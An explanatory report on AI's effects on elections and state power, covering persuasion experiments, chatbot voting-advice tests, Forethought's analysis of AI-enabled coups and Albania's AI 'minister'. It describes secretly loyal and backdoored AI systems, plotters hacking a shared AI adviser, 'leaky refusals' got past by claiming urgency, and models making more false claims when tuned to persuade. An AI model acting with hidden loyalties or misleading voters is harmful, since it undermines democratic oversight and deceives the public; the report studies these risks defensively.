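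Chatbots were more persuasive when they gave more information. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was an instruction to present facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

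More claims also meant more wrong ones. Overall, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it had instructions to use information and 78% when it had other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
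|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these figures, a person would hear six or seven inaccurate claims in the most persuasive kind of conversation and about one in an average conversation.

However, the falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than the reason people change their minds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. So an honest chatbot might persuade just as well, but a developer that rewards its model only for changing minds could make it less honest.

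### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns already employ professional persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared such people with AI in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a model. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

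| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

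The researchers then invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, these debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but the debaters were only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. They remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

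The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly a debater's length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. That advantage may therefore come mostly from how much the models write. The set-up may also have contributed, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared paragraphs might do better. Nobody in these experiments spoke aloud or met face to face.

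Participants were bad at telling when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Whether they thought the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People seem to have taken a large number of factual claims as a sign of a sound case, much as the physicians accepted wrong answers with citations that seemed to support them.

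The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Participants gave real money, but donating an extra 21 pence is very different from changing a vote.

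In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which can't be distinguished from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

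### From a survey answer to a vote

These experiments measured what people said or did in a paid study, usually within minutes of a one-sided conversation. Chatbots would have a much smaller effect on votes in a campaign, for reasons the researchers largely accept.

In the 2026 experiments, the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants received about £12 an hour, and few people would spend that long discussing a single policy with a stranger unpaid. Those who volunteer for such studies may also be more willing than others to hear an argument out. The researchers say these conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

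The study also ends before participants hear any counterarguments. A Trump supporter who has just spent six minutes hearing the case for Harris gives a rating with that case fresh in mind. In a campaign, the same person would then go back to friends, family and a news feed that mostly favour Trump, and see his advertisements for weeks. Voting also takes more effort than moving a slider, since it means registering in time and going to a polling station, so someone who has moved from 45 to 55 on the scale may not vote at all.

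Participants might also give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such politeness would be unlikely to last ten months. Their argument is reasonable, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that did last, and doesn't establish how much of the other 11 points was a real change of mind that faded.

A rough estimate for the whole electorate multiplies three quantities:

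Average shift on election day = share of voters reached × immediate shift × share of the shift that remains

Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters (an invented and probably generous figure) to have a conversation like those in the 2026 study. The average shift across all voters would be 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points on the 100-point scale, if the conversations took place ten months before the election, and 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points, if they all took place on the eve of the vote. Neither figure is a percentage of votes, since most people's ratings are too far from the middle for such a shift to change their choice. The nearly sevenfold difference matters because a campaign can choose when to approach people.

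The experiments can't measure how many voters chatbots reach in practice, and that number may be growing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that American campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations by text. The owner of a popular chatbot has the easiest access to voters, but only users who discuss an election with the chatbot at some length would count towards its reach. Many of them also return repeatedly, and it is still unknown whether repeated conversations increase the effect or only keep the first effect from fading.

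Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if rival campaigns all have access to the same persuasive models, the companies supplying them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. Two candidates might buy access to the same model, but only one would get good arguments from it.

### The sceptics' case

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people have greatly overestimated generative AI's effect on elections. Before the 2024 elections, commentators predicted a flood of convincing fakes and a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects did not occur and that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

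Voters are hard to persuade by any means. Party loyalty often forms early in life and affects how people interpret new information. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. Their nine new experiments gave the same result. In another study, researchers showed more than 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

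If an advertisement changes almost no votes, a chatbot with four times the effect may still change very few.

Simon and Altay also stress that a message has no effect unless someone sees it, and campaigns already send voters more than they can take in. False stories were plentiful before AI, and most of their audience is a small group who go looking for them, so producing more doesn't create more readers. Campaigns have also been slow to use AI for anything ambitious. A report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that in 2024 most campaign teams used AI for tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts, and that many staff lacked the skills to do more.

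Finally, the sceptics worry that alarm can itself reduce people's trust in elections and draw attention away from larger threats, such as obstacles to voting, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists.

Much of Simon and Altay's argument holds up well against the newer experiments. They had already pointed out that participants in persuasion studies are paid to talk to a chatbot, and they quote a study by Chen and colleagues that found traditional campaigning much easier to scale. Their July 2025 claim that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages holds up less well, because a year later models had beaten champion debaters in text conversations. It is still unclear who would have those conversations voluntarily.

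The argument from attention also applies better to advertisements and fake videos than to chatbots. An advertisement interrupts people who want to do something else, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has already decided to pay attention. The field experiments that found no effect tested unsolicited campaign messages, not advice that voters had asked for.

The quiet elections of 2024 also can't show much about the effects of asking chatbots for political information, because few voters did so then. A survey in six countries that Simon and Altay cite found that 24% of people had used generative AI to get information in 2024, but only 5% had used it for the latest news. A larger survey the following year put the figure for news at 7%. According to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, about half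 of American adults were using chatbots by 2026, and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them. Many of those searches may have had nothing to do with politics. In the Netherlands, the research programme AlgoSoc found that one in ten citizens were likely to ask AI for election advice.

### When a good argument changes someone's mind

Sceptics also object that persuasion is not always something to fear. Simon and Altay call it essential to democracy, because it is how societies settle disputes without force. People often change their minds when they hear a strong argument, and they are right to. In one study, conversations with language models reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. If a model can correct false beliefs without weakening true ones, its influence is partly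 beneficial.

The model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than the one without that instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that talking to AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

But participants in the 2026 experiments barely noticed which persuaders were making inaccurate claims, which suggests that listeners can't be relied on to tell good arguments from bad. Simon and Altay concede that a model can select true facts to support a dubious position. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the December studies, Argyle adds that the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A person who talks to one chatbot with partisan instructions hears only one position, however good the arguments for it are.

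Persuasion is therefore easiest to defend when it is open. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, just as people reading a party leaflet know its purpose. Users of a chatbot with hidden political instructions believe they are consulting an impartial source, and may not think to look for the other side's arguments.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that this belief matters. In this experiment on economic misconceptions, researchers asked ChatGPT to persuade people of the view that most academic economists hold, in three exchanges and without deception. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. In the mayor experiment by Fisher and colleagues, however, people who noticed a slant showed no sign of being less affected, though the groups were small. If perceived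 bias does weaken a chatbot's influence, disclosure would protect voters to some extent.

### Two parties for most Dutch voters

Some voters ask chatbots directly whom to vote for. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the national data protection authority tested how well chatbots answer. It judged the answers against long-established Dutch online voting aids, such as Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which ask people for their views on a list of issues and match them with the parties' positions. The authority made up 1,500 voter profiles and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's chatbot, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

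Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. According to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote*, the chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for left-leaning profiles and the PVV for right-leaning ones, and hardly ever recommended centre parties.

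Many voters really are closest to one of those two parties, so the 56% is not an error rate. Judging it requires knowing how often the two parties should have come first. If the profiles had been spread evenly over 12 parties (an invented number), the correct share for two of them would have been about 17%. AlgoSoc also reports that the chatbots almost never named parties such as the Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, even for voters who matched those parties' positions perfectly, which is stronger evidence of bad advice than the 56%.

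TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority said the chatbots were not deliberately biased and that the faults were "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate". The pattern supports this, because anyone who wanted to tilt the election would be unlikely to promote both the far right and its main opponents on the left. More likely, a model produces the most probable text, and the party that the training data mention most often alongside "left-wing" or "right-wing" is a probable answer, whatever else the voter has said about farming or pensions. A voting aid avoids this because it compares positions one by one.

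Unbalanced answers are thus poor evidence of intent, even when they all lean one way, as in Convovo's test of Grok and GPT. But if one in ten voters asked a chatbot and most followed its advice, a small party like the CDA would lose votes whether or not anyone had planned it.

### Wrong deadlines before the American midterms

Voters can also lose their vote by getting the procedure wrong. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the democracy research nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results from an ongoing test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group ran the test, using questions that real voters ask about candidates, polls and voting rules.

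The chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate 13.9% of the time. In 5.9% the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. For instance, when a user asked Anthropic's Claude about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones.

Error rates varied widely around the average, and they depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven tools answered the same number of questions, the average implies that the other four were wrong only about 7% of the time.

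Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the testing through its API, so some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. If that comparison was sound, it largely answers the objection. But it was internal, so outsiders can't verify it, and they also have to rely on Anthropic's account of what its safeguards would have changed.

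The test also found weaknesses other than factual errors. When users asked about accusations against a candidate, the tools tended to cite less trustworthy websites. When users asked who was winning, all the tools commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group told NPR that such markets can be manipulated, so someone with enough money to move the odds could influence chatbots' answers about a race.

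NPR tested whether chatbots would recommend candidates in New York. Its reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and sent the same requests to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI. All five declined at first. When the reporters claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list, such as the most left-leaning candidates on abortion, all except Gemini named candidates for the races on the ballot. Chambers calls these "leaky refusals".

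Whether that is a failure is debatable. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that chatbots should explain where candidates stand but shouldn't recommend any. Yet the user had named the issue and the direction, and a voting aid would also have produced a match. But a voting aid applies one published method to everybody, while a chatbot's method is hidden and can send people to a party that doesn't suit them, as the Dutch test showed. People are also more likely to follow a list than an essay without checking it, particularly if they're in a hurry.

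### Why the error rates can't be ranked

The table shows why we can't conclude from the results of such tests that chatbots serve one country's voters better than another's.

| Test | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch authority, advice for invented voters | One of two parties named first | Over 56% |
| US midterms, questions on how to vote | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 13.9% |
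| US midterms, questions on how to vote | Errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| US midterms, all questions | Clear factual errors | 5.1% |
| US midterms, all questions | Clear errors or misleading claims | 10.9% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025, false claims in the news | Answers with false information | 35% |

The four figures from the midterm study come from the same tools in the same month, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest. NewsGuard picked claims it knew to be false and in circulation, so its questions were harder than the ones voters usually ask. The Dutch authority didn't count factual errors.

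Even if researchers agreed on what counts as an error, a chatbot's measured error rate would depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 14% of questions about voting procedure and on 3% of all others (invented figures). Its error rate will be 8.5% on a test in which half the questions concern procedure, but 4.1% if only a tenth do. A fair estimate of the harm to voters would require knowing the mix of questions voters ask, which the AI companies know but outsiders can only guess at.

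It would also need a comparison with what voters would have done otherwise. Simon and Altay point out that friends, relatives and colleagues get things wrong all the time, and people cope with this without much trouble. A chatbot may well be more accurate than a relative, but its mistakes can reach more people. A relative who gets the registration deadline wrong misleads one family, and a neighbour may correct the mistake. A chatbot can give the same wrong deadline to thousands of people in the district, including neighbours who might otherwise have corrected it.

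## What happens when government work passes to AI loyal to one faction

A faction that wants to rule a country needs soldiers, police officers, tax officials and clerks to carry out its orders. If AI systems did that work and obeyed only the faction, it might be able to rule without anyone else's consent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. They cover both sudden seizures of power and gradual ones, in which an elected leader removes one check on his power after another.

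### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Their argument has five steps.

1. Even dictators depend on large numbers of people to carry out their orders.
2. Those people can refuse, leak the plan or resign.
3. AI systems will become able to do their work.
4. Leaders may obtain systems that follow orders a person would refuse.
5. A small group could then take or keep power without the consent of the people it used to need.

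Suppose a minister wants the benefits office to stop payments in districts that vote for the opposition. An official could refuse or call a newspaper, and that risk may keep the minister from giving the order. If software handles the files alone and follows the minister's instructions, no official in the office is there to refuse the order or report it.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people involved. Suppose a plan needs 500 officials and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it (both figures are invented). The chance that it stays secret is then 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If 500 copies of one AI model do the work instead and all react to the order in the same way, there is in effect only one decision, and at the same 1% risk the plan has a 99% chance of staying secret. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, all 500 copies will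 refuse, whereas some of the officials would probably have complied.

People also refuse less reliably than the second step suggests. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies rarely had one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army is already behind them. If everyone believes this, a minority can succeed even if most soldiers preferred the old government.

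A faction would therefore not need to replace a whole army. Davidson thinks it could be enough if 10% of military AI systems obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Systems that only give advice could also help the plotters. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all the coup has broad support. An officer who doubted this and asked a colleague would hear the same thing, because the colleague had asked the same adviser.

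### Open and secret loyalty

A system is openly loyal if its builders make it obey one office-holder and other people can know this. A president might argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Forethought imagines officials who, under pressure from a foreign rival, train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots were bought, the president could attempt one after discovering that the robots will carry out an illegal order.

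A secretly loyal system appears to serve the ministry or army that uses it while it advances someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be an official, an employee or a foreign government. Davidson doubts that heads of state would usually need secrecy, since they could declare that the systems ought to obey them.

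Open and hidden loyalties have to be prevented in different ways. Parliament can debate a robot army that openly answers to the president and refuse to fund it. If the loyalty is hidden, someone with technical skill and access to the system has to find it before Parliament can act.

Forethought also describes a danger that requires neither kind of loyalty. A few people might gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or political strategy. They could use it to take power directly, or to get loyal systems into the army.

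### How much of this is possible now

The first two steps of the argument describe the world today. The rest depend on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought says these are far beyond today's AI and acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such systems will exist.

| Part of the argument | Present systems | What a coup would require |
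|---|---|---|
| AI in government work | Officials use it as an assistant | AI does the work with few or no people who could object |
| Open loyalty | Companies and agencies can give a chatbot one-sided instructions | Autonomous weapons or enforcement systems that obey one leader |
| Secret loyalty | Models can learn to deceive, in basic ways that are easy to discover | Systems that pass careful tests and pursue a hidden aim for years |

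*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, cites figures showing that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Those employees can still refuse an order, so the figure shows only a growing reliance on AI advice.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three grades of political or hostile corruption. They consider ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, the least worrying because anyone who asks enough political questions can detect it. That seems too reassuring, since outsiders have found political leanings in public chatbots but couldn't establish their cause, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that removing a bias is difficult.

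The next level is a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, then does something harmful. For example, a military drone might work perfectly in tests but fail to attack any vehicle that carries a certain mark. Banerjee and Aarne say such triggers are already technically feasible, and they are harder to find than a bias because they can stay inactive during testing.

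The most serious of these is secret loyalty, in which the model needs no trigger and works out for itself, in each new situation, how to advance the interests of whoever it secretly serves. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, autonomy and situational awareness this would take. They expect that models may gain these abilities in the near future, but give no date.

They also disagree with Forethought about who is most likely to try. They rank foreign states first because they have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging other technologies. They rate company insiders as moderately likely. Forethought is more worried about company leaders, who could order changes that a spy would have to make in secret. Neither ranking is based on known cases of secret loyalty, since neither report describes one outside research.

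### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It had begun as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Rama gave it a role in public procurement and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", DW reports. In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

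Even if that is true of the software, the people who run it may have both. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and manages Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director general and her deputy, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors were still investigating in September 2026, and ABC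 Color found no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself.

The allegations do show what is wrong with the promise. A crooked contractor may have to bribe most of the ten officials who score bids for a road, but if one system scores every bid, he needs only one person who can alter it. Alfapress' *New York Times*, which relays that newspaper's reporting, raises the question of whether someone could program such a minister to ignore evidence of corruption. A single system could also make tampering easier to trace, if it recorded every change and outsiders could read the record. But AKSHI has long kept contracts and financial data confidential, according to ACQJ's *SPAK also at AKSHI*.

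So far Diella seems to have decided very little. A year after the appointment, the head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

The opposition asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges consider Diella a data-processing platform that has no legal personality and can't act independently. The decrees had made the prime minister responsible for setting it up and running it. The court added that an AI system can't create, transfer or replace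 powers that the law gives to officials, and that institutions must be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated its data. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The ruling makes it clearer who is legally responsible for Diella, but a losing bidder still can't tell from it who can change how the system treats his bid. That could be the prime minister's office, AKSHI or a supplier.

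Albania's prosecutors, opposition and courts all remained able to act, and nothing in this resembles a coup. A less noticed plan may matter more for the argument about refusal. *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект* reports that Albania has begun trialling AI in the legal departments of its administration and intends to extend it to all levels. Rama says the aim is to improve the administration. But government lawyers often tell ministers when an order is illegal, so it matters whether the software assists them or replaces them.

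### Could institutions prevent it?

Armies and ministries can decline to buy systems that obey one person. Generals, legislators and judges would have to accept the change while they still had the power to stop it, so they would have at least one more chance to refuse. Forethought agrees that openly loyal systems won't appear by default. It fears that a war, or the threat of one, would rush the decision, and that a head of state could present the systems' obedience as the normal chain of command. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid a robot army that obeys the president.

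Rival factions also watch one another. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He attributes this to the weapons needing soldiers and to the fact that several manufacturers would have had to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would not need to collude with others. Rivalry therefore protects a country less if one group gets far ahead. Forethought expects AI development to become more concentrated as costs rise and as AI speeds up AI research. When it made this forecast, only three companies had led a prominent test of difficult science questions, though three is enough for them to check one another.

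AI might even resist unlawful orders better than officials do, because it doesn't depend on a salary. An official who refuses may lose her job, and Australia's welfare agency kept raising false debts for years after tribunals began rejecting them. Forethought accepts this argument and recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it.

It is hard to decide what the law requires when the president and parliament each claim to have it on their side. Forethought considers three ways to settle this and finds a danger in each. A system that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives that person too much power. One that defers completely to a court would let the judges stage a coup. If a system interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole that no reasonable person would accept. Forethought advises testing systems on as many strange and disputed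 cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

AI that obeys the law also gives little protection against a leader who changes the law first. Davidson describes how elected leaders fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and then use legal changes to gather power. AI that followed each new law would help them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raises the opposite worry, that some illegal acts turn out well. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and an army that enforced every law perfectly might have stopped them. Davidson concedes that law-following AI could make a country too rigid.

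Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but he calls the number "very made up", and no data support it or the figures behind it. He reaches it by imagining two uncertain steps with a chance of about 40% each, which would give 16%. He then wonders whether his estimate should be higher because both companies and governments could attempt a coup.

### Rules, audits, shared access and several suppliers

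Forethought first proposes rules that developers would train into their models and write into contracts with governments. Government AI shouldn't serve a party, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Models should also refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI, and should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would restore some of the risk of a leak that plotters face today.

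Rules don't help if the system only appears to follow them, so Forethought also wants independent auditors to look for hidden aims. The auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it, and the security around all of this would have to apply to the company's own executives too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar checks but doubt that an audit can ever provide certainty, so they would also monitor systems in use and block harmful actions. They consider all these methods still badly underdeveloped.

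A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that even removable safeguards may deter people who would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

The third remedy is to give more people access to powerful AI, so that nobody has a decisive advantage. Forethought would share tools for political strategy widely, but give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. It would keep military tools out of general circulation and have several government bodies oversee them. Sharing reduces the risk of a coup but can increase the risk that terrorists or hostile states get the same tools.

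Finally, governments should buy from several independent suppliers. How they combine the systems matters a great deal. Suppose each supplier's systems have a 5% chance (an invented figure) of being secretly loyal to someone, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that a hidden master can use force |
|---|---|
| One supplier for the whole army | 5% |
| Two suppliers, each running half the army | 9.75% for at least half, 0.25% for all of it |
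| Two suppliers' systems in every weapon, both of which must agree | 0.25% |

If plotters need only a tenth of the army, simply dividing it between two suppliers makes a coup more likely, because a failure at either one would be enough. Davidson suggests having one company's system control a robot and giving another company's system the power to shut it down. This keeps the risk low only if the suppliers are independent. Forethought warns that they wouldn't be if both used the same AI project's models to design their systems.

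Double control also has a drawback in a real war, because anyone who secretly commands either system can stop the weapon from firing. The chance that at least one of the two systems is compromised is again 9.75%.

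## Whether human review works, and which decisions critics would reserve for people

Two AI systems that check each other may share the same fault or be secretly controlled by the same party, so most laws rely instead on human review, under which a person must check an automated output, and be able to overrule it, before or after it takes effect. This protects an honest claimant only if the reviewer notices that the output is wrong.

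### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, people must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

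The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an official who signs forty files an hour without opening them has, on paper, decided every case. The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument, that its clients made the actual decisions, when a woman asked what data it held about her. A lender had refused her a loan because of negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

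In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), rejected this argument. It held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

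Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about what banks do with the scores. The CJEU did not say how often people must follow a score before the score counts as a decision. A benefits office whose officials overturn one in ten of its software's flags might argue that it doesn't draw strongly on them.

A 2025 ruling covered what explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer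 how much different data would have changed the result, for example that two more years at the same address would have been enough. If the company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This helps against secrecy and against explanations that only a programmer could follow, but it doesn't make a complex model understandable. A company that used a language model may be unable to say which principles the model applied, since the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. The company could still change one detail in the file at a time and report how the model's answer changes.

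The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. Article 14, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system.

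Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on every screen, but the agency using the software decides how many files an official must finish in a day. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority, but sets no limit on their workload.

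A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The version of the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because crews of two or more in the flight-simulator study showed automation bias as often as people working alone. However, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

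Article 14's duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

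### Teachers who left harsh grades in place

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals correct a machine's mistakes. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had been wrongly graded 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. A list beside the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. It was 8 in one version of the exercise, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, making the 5 too lenient.

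Each teacher then gave a grade of their own, and the researchers calculated:

Gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Error in the suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh grades, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, though the 95% confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the AI label had a significantly worse effect on harsh grades than on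 lenient ones.

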